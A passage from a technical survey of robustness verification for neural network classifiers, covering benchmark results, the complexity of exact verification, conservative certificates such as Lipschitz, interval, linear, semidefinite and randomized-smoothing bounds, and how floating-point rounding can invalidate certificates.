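| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet images | 138 million parameters | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Hard problems from certified training | Seven-layer convolutional | 6 min | 38 of 60 |

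The ACAS Xu problems are the best measure of progress, because researchers have used them for years. When they were new, a single problem could take days, and some never finished. Three tools can now solve each of the 186 problems within two minutes. The results also show how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a basic tool that runs an attack and then computes conservative bounds without branching, proved 54 of the properties. α,β-CROWN, which does branch, proved 139 and refuted the other 47.

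The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it seems for a network with 138 million parameters, because some of the problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, and a small perturbation leaves most neurons stable in a network of any size. The CIFAR-100 result understates how well the tool works on ordinary images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, had removed the images that a simple conservative bound could certify.

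The 60 hard problems come from a larger experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe. The experiment used the leading solver, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 images for each of six networks trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs (2,994) timed out. These timeouts can make networks hard to compare. At ℓ∞ radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of the images undecided. A wider version had 60.3%, with 14.3% undecided. The robust accuracy of the standard network therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, and that of the wider one between 60.3% and 74.6%. Because these ranges overlap, we cannot tell which network is more robust.

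### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example in an ℓ∞ ball is NP-complete. This means that one can check a proposed adversarial example in polynomial time, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It also means that a polynomial-time method for deciding whether an adversarial example exists could be used to solve every other problem whose solutions one can check in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

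A construction in Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. Such a formula is a list of m clauses like "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The value of a literal is x for "A" and 1 − x for "not A". Each clause gets four ReLUs:

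- one for each of the three literals, which outputs ReLU(value − ½) and has weight ⅔;
- one for the clause, which outputs ReLU(average value − ⅓) and has weight −1.

If t literals of a clause are true, the literal neurons contribute t/3, and the clause neuron subtracts (t − 1)/3 if t is at least 1. A satisfied clause therefore adds 1/3, and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. Soltanalian proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 cannot produce a higher output than the assignment obtained by rounding them. The highest possible output is therefore m/3 if the formula is satisfiable, and at most (m − 1)/3 if it is not.

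The class boundary lies halfway between these values, and the starting input has every coordinate equal to ½, which gives an output of −m/6. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around this input contains every assignment. The ball contains an adversarial example if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so a polynomial-time exact robustness test would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Deciding whether a network is robust is the opposite question, and it is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt, for any proof system whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness. The long lists of parts in branch and bound are therefore probably due at least partly to the difficulty of the problem.

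Having few inputs does not always make the problem easy. Froese and colleagues study a basic version of it, whether any input makes a network's output positive. Listing the regions takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. This is polynomial for a fixed number of inputs d and layers ℓ, but the exponent grows with d. They prove that this version is W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer, which under a standard assumption of complexity theory rules out an algorithm where d affects only a separate factor and not the exponent. For deeper networks, they prove hardness at higher levels of the W-hierarchy. If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

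Froese and colleagues also argued that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the number of variables. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, a month after they revised their paper, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Their running-time lower bounds are therefore no longer supported. The refutation does not itself provide a faster verifier, but the proofs no longer rule one out. The NP-hardness results do not use the hypothesis and still stand, and whether P equals NP remains open.

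Soltanalian shows that exact verification can stay hard even when a network's weights are not precisely chosen. The proof adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. If an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, randomized algorithms could solve all problems in NP in polynomial time, which researchers also consider unlikely. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on contrived problems but fast on average after a little random noise is added to them.

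The proof starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated under every assignment. The network's highest output is then at least m/60 above or below the class boundary. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but with a smaller constant, so the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). The October refutation does not affect this argument, which makes no assumption about exponential time.

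Soltanalian's theorem concerns networks that an adversary may choose before the noise is added, and it does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify. It is compatible with both the certified-training experiment, in which 95% of runs finished, and the undecided images of Liao and colleagues. The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to whether an exact method will finish on a particular network, so the practical test is to run the method on a sample of inputs and count the timeouts.

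## Getting a conservative certificate for a neural network

A conservative method replaces the score with a simpler quantity that never exceeds it in the perturbation ball, so it doesn't need to search the regions of a ReLU network. The method certifies the input if that quantity stays positive throughout the ball. Lipschitz, interval and linear bounds all work this way. Randomized smoothing instead changes the classifier and certifies the new one.

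The two-neuron network from the previous section,

f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

is a convenient test case. Its score is 2 at both (1, 0) and (0, 0), but its robust radii there are 1 and √2.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant K limits how much a score can change per unit of distance. The certified radius for a two-class score is

CR(x) = |f(x)| / K.

With several classes, the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score replaces f(x), and K bounds how fast that gap can change.

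The test is sufficient because the score can fall by at most Kr within distance r, so it stays positive if Kr is less than f(x). The test isn't necessary, because the score may fall more slowly than K per unit distance on the way to the boundary. A computed K can also be too large, since software usually multiplies the constants of the separate layers, as in the two-stage linear example.

The two-neuron network is steepest where both neurons are active and the score is 2 − 2x₂, so its true constant is 2. The product of the layers' constants is √2 × 1 × √2, which is also 2. The certified radius is therefore 2/2 = 1 at both inputs.

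At (1, 0) the certificate is exact, because the score falls at the full rate of 2 along the straight path to the boundary point (1, 1). Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score falls by only √2 per unit of distance, so the certificate at (0, 0) is too small. Measuring K only inside the ball would not help, because every ball around (0, 0) contains points where the slope is 2.

Leino attributes much of the loss to corners in the decision boundary. The points at a given distance from a corner lie on an arc, but the points where a ReLU network has a given score form straight pieces. The edge of the certified region is made of these pieces, so it cannot match the arc. Leino considers a corner where d flat pieces of boundary meet at right angles, and a cube of side r just opposite it. If the lines of equal score run parallel to the boundary, no point in the cube receives a certificate at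 radius r. Only the points within r of the corner are not robust at that radius, and they fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. The other 99.75% of the ten-dimensional cube is robust but uncertified, including a point r√10 from the boundary.

### Interval bounds

Interval bounds give every neuron a lower and an upper limit, working forward from the input. Adding two neurons adds their lower limits and their upper limits, multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two limits, and a ReLU applies max(0, z) to each. If the two neurons' inputs lie in [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂], the lower bound on the score is

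2 − ReLU(u₁) + ReLU(l₂).

Each rule returns an interval that contains every value the neuron can take, so the final interval contains every score that the network can produce in the ball. This makes the test sufficient. It is not necessary, because addition combines extreme values that may never occur together. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for x − x, although x − x is always 0.

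At (1, 0), both neurons' inputs lie between 1 − √2 r and 1 + √2 r. While the lower limit is positive, the bound is

2 − (1 + √2 r) + (1 − √2 r) = 2 − 2√2 r,

which reaches zero at r = 1/√2, or about 0.707. The first neuron reaches its upper limit up and to the right of (1, 0), and the second reaches its lower limit up and to the left. No single input does both.

At (0, 0) the limits are −√2 r and √2 r, and the bound is 2 − √2 r. The bound reaches zero at r = √2, so the interval certificate is exact. The second neuron outputs 0 over half the ball, including the point where the first neuron is largest, so an input in the ball attains the bound.

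These figures come from bounding each neuron's input directly over the ℓ2 disc. Ordinary interval arithmetic starts from a box, so it must first enclose the disc in a square, which reduces the two radii to 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds therefore suit the ℓ∞ norm, whose ball is already a box.

Mirman and colleagues prove that the losses can build up no matter what weights the network has. They place points on a line at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes. A network with one hidden layer can classify them robustly at every radius below 1. But once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine for α = 0.5), interval bounds cannot prove any such network robust at radius α around all of them. The score has to rise and fall repeatedly, which takes neurons with opposite slopes. These slopes cancel in the score, but their absolute values add up in the width of the interval.

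### A line above and a line below each ReLU

Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For an unstable neuron, whose input z can be anywhere from l < 0 to u > 0, they use

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The method replaces a neuron with the chord if the neuron lowers the score, and with the lower line if it raises the score. In a deep network, the method repeats this substitution from the last layer back to the input. This gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the score, so the test is sufficient. The function's minimum over the ball is its value at the centre minus r times the dual norm of its weights, as for a linear classifier.

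At (1, 0) and radius 0.9, the limits are about −0.273 and 2.273. With the chord for the first neuron and slope α = 1 for the second,

f(x) ≥ 1.756 + 0.107x₁ − 1.893x₂.

The right-hand side is 1.864 at (1, 0), and its weights have norm 1.896, so its minimum in the ball is 1.864 − 0.9 × 1.896, or about 0.157. This is positive, so the test certifies the ball. The true minimum is 0.2, while interval bounds give −0.273. The linear bound is below 0.2 because the lines allow outputs that a ReLU cannot produce. This gap grows with r, and the largest radius the test certifies is about 0.970.

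The slope α can be chosen freely, and the test is sufficient for any value. Slope 0 gives a radius of only 0.707 at (1, 0), but the radius it gives at (0, 0) is exact, while slope 1 gives 0.874 there.

| Input | Interval | Linear, α = 0 | Linear, α = 1 | Lipschitz | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.970 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0.874 | 1 | 1.414 |
| (2, 0) | 0.707 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

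Every method in the table is exact at some input and conservative at another. The crude interval bounds give a better certificate than the Lipschitz bound at (0, 0) but a worse one at (1, 0). At (2, 0) both neurons stay active up to a distance of 1.414, so the linear bounds need no approximation within that distance. Good software chooses α separately for each neuron and each input.

### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

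In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues studied how much better lines could improve this approach. The best convex description of a single ReLU is the triangle between the chord and the function max(0, z). They proved that this description limits how tight a large family of methods can be, including those that solve the dual problem, and called the limit a barrier. The resulting certificate may not be exact for the network, even though the triangle is tight for each neuron.

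At (1, 0) the barrier is 0.971, so even the best possible lines certify a radius only 0.001 larger than slope 1 does, still short of the robust radius of 1. Adding a constraint on both neurons together raises the certified radius to 1. The constraint is that two ReLU outputs never differ by more than their inputs do. Here the inputs differ by 2x₂, which is at most 2r in absolute value, so the score is at least 2 − 2r, which is positive for every r below 1.

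Such multi-neuron bounds require a lot of computation because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) apply them to only two or three neurons at a time. They pick these neurons by estimating where single-neuron bounds lose the most. Two neurons require 4 extra constraints, three require 20 and four would require 72. They used three kinds of bounds as the first step of an exact verifier, on 344 questions about whether a small change to an image could alter a network's outputs by more than a set amount. The networks were small, and each question had a time limit of 235 minutes.

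| Bounds in the first step | Solved, of 344 |
|---|---|
| Single-neuron | 202 |
| Multi-neuron, for a few selected neurons | 301 |
| Multi-neuron, for nearly all neurons | 94 |

The tightest bounds did worst overall because computing them used up the available time. On one network, however, they solved all 36 questions, compared with 29 for the selective method and 10 for single-neuron bounds. These figures measure how the bounds affect a complete verifier, so they do not directly measure how loose each bound is.

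### Semidefinite relaxation

A semidefinite relaxation also links neurons to one another. As Zhang explains, y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) ≤ 0. The products y² and yz make the problem hard. The relaxation replaces each product with its own variable and arranges these variables in a matrix representing all pairwise products of 1, z and y. When the variables equal the products they replace, the matrix has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first. The relaxation drops this rank condition and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

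Without the rank condition, every output that a ReLU can produce still satisfies the remaining conditions, so the relaxed distance to an adversarial example is never larger than the true distance. The certificate is therefore sufficient, but it is no longer necessary because the solver may return a matrix that corresponds to no input.

Zhang's conditions for exactness apply to an attacker with a narrower goal than changing the class: to bring the hidden layer's outputs within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For one neuron with starting input a and target t, the relaxation is exact if and only if

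ρ ≥ |t|, or ρ < t / (1 − min(0, a/t)).

If a = −1 and t = 1, the relaxation is therefore loose when ρ is at least ½ but less than 1.

| Network | ρ | True distance | Relaxed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One ReLU | 0.75 | 1.25 | about 1.15 |
| Two ReLUs in a row | 0.4 | 1.6 | about 1.43 |

In the last row, the added depth makes the relaxation inexact, even though applying a ReLU twice gives the same function as applying it once.

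For a hidden layer with weight matrix W, starting input a and target vector t, Zhang proves exactness in two cases. In the trivial case, the starting input already meets the target. In the other, both of these inequalities hold:

ρ < t_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wa − t‖∞ < t_min² / (2ρκ).

Here t_min is the smallest target output and κ = ‖W‖² ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, which is large when WWᵀ is close to singular. So the target outputs must all be positive, the tolerance small and the starting point not too far away.

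Ordinary robustness is the limiting case in which ρ and the distance to the target both go to infinity. Zhang finds that the relaxation is often loose there. Even for the narrower goal, the relaxation was never exact for two or more layers in tests on a convolutional network. For the first layer alone, it was exact in every case, apart from numerical problems at extreme values of ρ. Each case took between 15 minutes and an hour.

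### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing starts from any base classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input number and returns the class that f is most likely to pick. If p is the probability of that class and q the probability of the runner-up, then Cohen and colleagues certify g at every radius below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

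A standard normal variable is below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. With two classes, q = 1 − p, so the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

To see why this is sufficient in the two-class case, consider how far p can fall when an attacker moves the input by δ. Many base classifiers have the same p at x. By an argument based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, the one whose probability falls furthest is a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability after the move is

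Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The actual base classifier does at least as well, so g keeps its prediction.

The same step makes the certificate no longer necessary for robustness. The radius has to hold for the worst base classifier with these probabilities, and the actual one may allow a much larger radius.

### Tight but not exact

Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius is tight. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p and q yields a smoothed classifier that changes its prediction, so nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from these probabilities alone. Two earlier methods used the same information but certified smaller radii, so their certificates were sufficient but not tight.

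For a linear base classifier, the radius is also exact. Noise moves the score w·x + b by a normal amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so the predicted class has probability

p = Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖₂)).

For a linear classifier, R = σΦ⁻¹(p) equals |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, the distance from x to the decision boundary. For example, with the classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, the point (0.5, 0.75) is 0.5 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, p is Φ(1), or about 0.841, so R is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

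At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that never changes its prediction but receives an arbitrarily small certificate. For instance, let f return class B between −0.613 and 0.613 and class A everywhere else, and let σ = 1. Under noise, f returns A with probability 0.54 at 0 and with a higher probability at every other input. The smoothed classifier g therefore returns A everywhere, and its robust radius is infinite. Its certified radius at 0 is only Φ⁻¹(0.54), or about 0.1. No larger radius can be certified from the probability 0.54 alone, because smoothing a linear classifier with the same probability at 0 would produce a tie at that distance.

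### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. In practice, one runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, counts how often it predicts each class, and uses a lower confidence bound on p. In the linear example, a lower bound of 0.83 reduces the radius from 0.5 to 0.477. About 10,000 samples would typically give such a bound with a failure probability of 0.1%. With 100,000 samples, the radius would be about 0.493.

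The loss is greatest when the prediction is very stable. If f is constant, the robust radius is infinite and all n samples agree. But the lower confidence bound is then only α^(1/n), where α is the allowed failure probability, so the certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the largest radius that randomized smoothing can certify is about 1.91. A million samples would raise it only to about 2.17. This limit is the same for every classifier smoothed with the same settings, which is why graphs of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero at some radius.

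Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the standard confidence interval, which statisticians sometimes call "exact", is itself conservative because it fails less often than α allows. A randomized version has a failure probability of exactly α and gives larger radii, mostly for p close to 1. Voráček also gives a method that decides during sampling when to stop. Under the usual procedure, one cannot draw more samples and test again after an inconclusive result, because the first test has already used up the allowed failure probability.

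Cohen and colleagues also replace q with 1 − p, which is simple but weakens the certificate when there are many classes. If p = 0.4, q = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.147, but the simplified one gives no certificate because p is below ½.

### What the smoothing certificate covers

With probability at least 1 − α over the samples, the procedure either declines or returns a class and a radius that are correct for g. The usual α is 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 inputs is at most ten. Voráček notes that a confidence level describes the procedure and gives no guarantee about an individual estimate once the samples are drawn.

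The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. Smoothing the two-neuron network with σ = 0.5 gives p ≈ 0.9855 at (1, 0) and a certified radius of about 1.09. The original network reaches a tie at distance 1, so this radius would be false for f. It is correct for g because smoothing moves the boundary away from (1, 0).

The deployed system must therefore add noise and take a vote for every prediction. With few samples, the vote can be too close to call, and the program then abstains. Cohen and colleagues' program abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 samples per image and on 1% with 10,000. Just inside the certified radius, an attacker can push the probabilities of the two leading classes close to ½ each and make the program abstain often, even though g's prediction has not changed.

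### How much real networks lose

Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best single-neuron bounds for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ten MNIST images per network, attacks succeeded at distances between 1.5 and 5 times the certified ℓ∞ radius for networks trained ordinarily or against attacks, and at less than 1.5 times the certified radius for networks trained for certification. The attack distances are only upper bounds on the robust radii, so the true gap may be smaller.

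Their comparison with an exact solver is more informative. One network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained against attacks, classifies at least 65.6% of the MNIST test images correctly and robustly at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. The best single-neuron bounds certified 38.4%, so they missed robust images that make up at least 27% of the test set. For a network of the same size trained for certification, the exact figure is 85.55%, and the same bounds certified 82.76%.

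The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack also varies widely among networks from 2025 and 2026. It was 22.2 points for BRONet-M at its largest radius, but only 1.35 points for De Palma's networks at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, where an exact solver helped.

### Training a network to suit its certificate

Training for certification penalizes the worst scores that the bound allows anywhere in the ball, rather than wrong scores at the training image. The weights then change until the bound is good enough to certify, usually with fewer unstable neurons and less cancellation between them.

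This can improve the network as well as the certificate. In Salman and colleagues' comparison, the network trained for certification is robust on exactly 85.55% of the test images, while the one trained against attacks is robust on at most 83.75%. However, the network trained for certification has a higher ordinary error, 4.09% compared with 3.33%. Ordinary error rises steeply at larger radii. It reached 68% when the same small architecture was trained for radius 0.4, though the figures don't show how much of that was due to loose bounds and how much to the difficulty of being robust at that radius.

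Leino argues that training with loose bounds either leaves some robust points uncertified or oversimplifies the classifier, and gives a two-dimensional example. Two classes lie on either side of a boundary with a right-angled corner, and every point is at least r from the boundary. A network with two hidden neurons can represent this boundary with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it cannot certify all the points near the corner. Leino then trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden neurons. Only the largest certified almost all the points, so certification took 100 times as many neurons as representing the boundary.

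The smaller networks rounded off the corner, which made certification easier but misplaced the boundary. A loose bound can therefore lead to wrong answers, and comparing certificates with attacks on the finished network will not reveal this problem. Leino adds that training favors rounded scores only near the training points, so certificates may generalize worse than predictions do. The suggested remedy is smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The example is tiny, so the factor of 100 is not an estimate for image classifiers.

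A tighter bound isn't always better for training. Salman and colleagues point out that training with interval bounds, which are often very loose, produced some of the best certified networks of the time because it adapted the networks to those bounds. Mirman and colleagues' theorem shows that this adaptation has limits.

For smoothing, the base classifier only has to recognize noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train it on images with added noise. With the same small architecture, their classifier had higher certified accuracy than a network trained with linear bounds at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to excessive regularization in the other network, where training had set many weights to zero. Noise also obscures detail in the images, and raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 67% to 44%.

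### Choosing a method

| Method | Norms it suits | Work per input | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | ℓ2 | One run of the network, once K is known | Certifying every prediction of a network designed to have a small K |
| Interval | ℓ∞ | About two runs | Large networks trained with interval bounds |
| Linear | ℓ∞, also ℓ1 and ℓ2 | Grows with the number of neurons and layers | Medium-sized networks, including those not trained for certification |
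| Semidefinite | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Minutes to an hour, even for small networks | Small networks, when linear bounds fail |
| Smoothing | ℓ2 with Gaussian noise | Often 100,000 runs | Networks too large for the other methods, if a small failure probability is acceptable |

The norm often determines the choice of method before network size or budget does. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ divides its radius by about 388. A smoothing certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255 (about 0.03).

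For an existing network that cannot be retrained, linear bounds are usually the best starting point, and branch and bound can resolve some of the inputs that the bounds fail to certify. If the network is too large for that, smoothing can still be used, but an ordinary network may classify noisy images badly, and the smoothed classifier has to be deployed in its place. If one can choose and train the network, bounds that take little compute become competitive, because training can make them much tighter.

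The number of inputs to be certified also matters. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify a single ImageNet photograph by smoothing. They certified 500 photographs, and 10,000 would have taken almost 13 days at that rate. A Lipschitz certificate takes almost no computation beyond the prediction itself, so a system can compute one for every input it receives.

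## Checking that a computed certificate is really sufficient

A proof that a test is sufficient usually assumes exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds most results to a limited number of digits. The program can therefore certify a radius that the proof does not justify, even when it uses the exact distance formula for linear classifiers.

### Where rounding enters

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and a classifier has the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. At the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 1 and the norm of the weights is √3, so the robust radius is 1/√3, or about 0.5774. The machine rounds √3 down to 1.73 and returns 1/1.73 = 0.578, which is slightly too large. The perturbation (−0.334, −0.334, −0.333) has a norm of about 0.5779, so it lies inside the certified ball. The perturbed input is (0.666, 0.666, 0.667), where the score is −0.001, so the certificate is false.

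Rounding also affects the classifier itself. At the perturbed input, the machine rounds 1.332 to 1.33 and then 1.997 to 2.00, and gets a score of 0 instead of −0.001. The running program is therefore not quite the classifier in the theorem. The machine also computes an incorrect perturbation norm of 0.579, and so places this adversarial example outside the certified ball.

Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, which makes these errors far smaller but does not remove them.

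### Attacks inside the computed radius

Jin and colleagues built an attack that exploits rounding errors. It starts with a perturbation as long as the computed radius, pointing straight at the boundary, and then tries many perturbations that differ from it only in their last digits. Because rounding can also make a perturbation look shorter than it is, they counted successes in two ways. The weak criterion uses the norm that ordinary software computes, while the strong criterion uses an upper bound on the true norm, so that measurement error cannot produce a false success.

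They first attacked random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, testing 10,000 classifiers for each number of inputs. As the number of inputs grew, the success rate levelled off at about 50% under the weak criterion and 5% under the strong one. The rate under the weak criterion is about 50% because rounding makes the computed radius too large about half the time.

They then trained 45 linear classifiers, each to tell two of MNIST's handwritten digits apart. The attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of a classifier's test images under the weak criterion and up to 0.16% under the strong one. For one image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial perturbation had a computed norm of 333.6087764918924.

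For neural networks, they used only the weak criterion and worked in the opposite order. They moved each image in steps of 10⁻⁵ until the predicted class changed, then ran a verifier on the ball with that perturbation's length as its radius. A mixed-integer verifier should have certified none of these balls, but on an ordinarily trained network it certified them for 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%). The bound-propagation verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a much smaller network.

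The radii were chosen to make rounding errors as likely as possible to invalidate a certificate, so these percentages do not measure how often certificates are false in normal use. In the MNIST experiment, certifying a linear classifier at 99% of its computed radius would have left enough margin for the errors. But a certificate is supposed to exclude every adversarial example within its radius, and without a bound on the rounding error, nobody knows how much to reduce that radius.

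The attack also changed the predictions of smoothed classifiers on up to 21.11% of images, but rounding probably explains little of that. Each prediction was a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, and the attack counted as a success if any of 1,000 perturbations changed the result. At the same noise level, using 10,000 copies instead of 100 cut the success rate to 4.79%.

### Why subtracting a constant does not work

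Jin and colleagues show that subtracting the same small constant from every radius is not enough, because the error depends on the size of the numbers and on how many operations the program performs. With inputs of 3.3 billion and weights of 3.3 billionths, the error reached about 1,000. Subtracting 1,000 from every radius would eliminate almost every useful certificate.

Reducing the computed radius by a fixed percentage doesn't guarantee a sufficient certificate either. Suppose a machine that rounds to three significant digits computes the score x₁ + x₂ − 10.1 at the input (10.1, 0.06). The true score is 0.06, but the machine rounds 10.16 to 10.2 and gets 0.1, so the computed radius is about two thirds too large. Such errors arise when large numbers nearly cancel.

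With interval arithmetic, the size of the margin depends on the calculation. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, and reports the lower limit of the radius. In the first example, √3 lies between 1.73 and 1.74, which gives a radius between 0.574 and 0.579, so the program reports 0.574. In the second example, the score lies between 0 and 0.1, so the program certifies nothing.

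With this method, the attack's success rate on the random linear classifiers fell to zero for every number of inputs and under both criteria. Jin and colleagues also prove that the reported radius never exceeds the real-number radius if every operation returns an interval containing its true result. They tested the method only on linear classifiers.

### Rounding in the network itself

Interval arithmetic in the certifier gives a correct radius for the real-number classifier, but the deployed network still rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether a conservative certificate has enough slack to absorb the rounding error. The Lipschitz certifier in the test computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so all the remaining error came from the networks.

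The slack did not always prevent false certificates. For each of three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found 30 false certificates by crossing the decision boundary and then repeatedly halving the distance back to it. Their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

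Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. This leaves the real-number scores almost unchanged, but in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds away the last digits of the original values. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, the search found an ordinary image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10. A buyer who certifies somebody else's network therefore cannot assume that rounding is harmless.

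A larger Lipschitz constant would not help, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds the rounding error separately. Let m be the gap between the top score and a rival's as the deployed network computes it at x, and let L limit how fast the real-number gap can change. The new test certifies radius ε if, for every rival,

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

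E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other point of the ball. The proof uses E₁ to relate the computed gap at x to the real one, L to bound the change in the real gap across the ball, and E₂ to relate the real gap at the perturbed input to the computed one. A further condition rules out numbers too large for the format.

The test rejected all the false certificates that the searches had found, and it certified nothing on the tampered networks at the usual radii. The table shows how much this safety reduces the share of test inputs certified on normal networks. For the last column, Murray tightened the error bounds by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic.

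| Data | Ignoring the network's rounding | Including it | Including it, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the error bounds grow with the norm of the input, which is about 200 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10, compared with about 35 times on EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since both networks have the same architecture. At 16-bit precision, the test certified nothing.

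A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program that produced these results is a separate Python implementation without a formal proof.

### The same network on different machines

Rounding also depends on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ gives 512. Starting with 2⁵³, then adding the ones and then −2⁵³, gives 0, because rounding removes each 1 as it is added. The order depends on the hardware and software, and it can change between runs.

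Szász and colleagues used sums like this as triggers for hidden behaviour in an MNIST network. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version, run on a graphics card, classified 98.11% correctly when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

They gave these networks to eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All eight missed the trigger that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of addition. Four missed the middle one, and none missed the easiest. The hardest trigger never fired in the eight environments they tried, but a verifier that ignores the environment cannot rule out that it would fire in another.

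Building such a network takes a malicious designer who knows something about the deployment. The experiment shows that a bound on the real-number output may not bound the deployed output, but it does not suggest that ordinary networks behave this way. If the order of operations, precision and rounding rule are all known, interval arithmetic that follows them exactly is sound. Murray's error bound still requires the precision to match, but it holds for any order of addition within a dot product. The machine-checked proof covers only one order.

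### Testing a verifier on problems with known answers

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Competition problems are poor at exposing these errors because the correct answers are usually unknown. If no tool finds a counterexample, the organizers assume that the property holds, so a false certificate can pass unnoticed.

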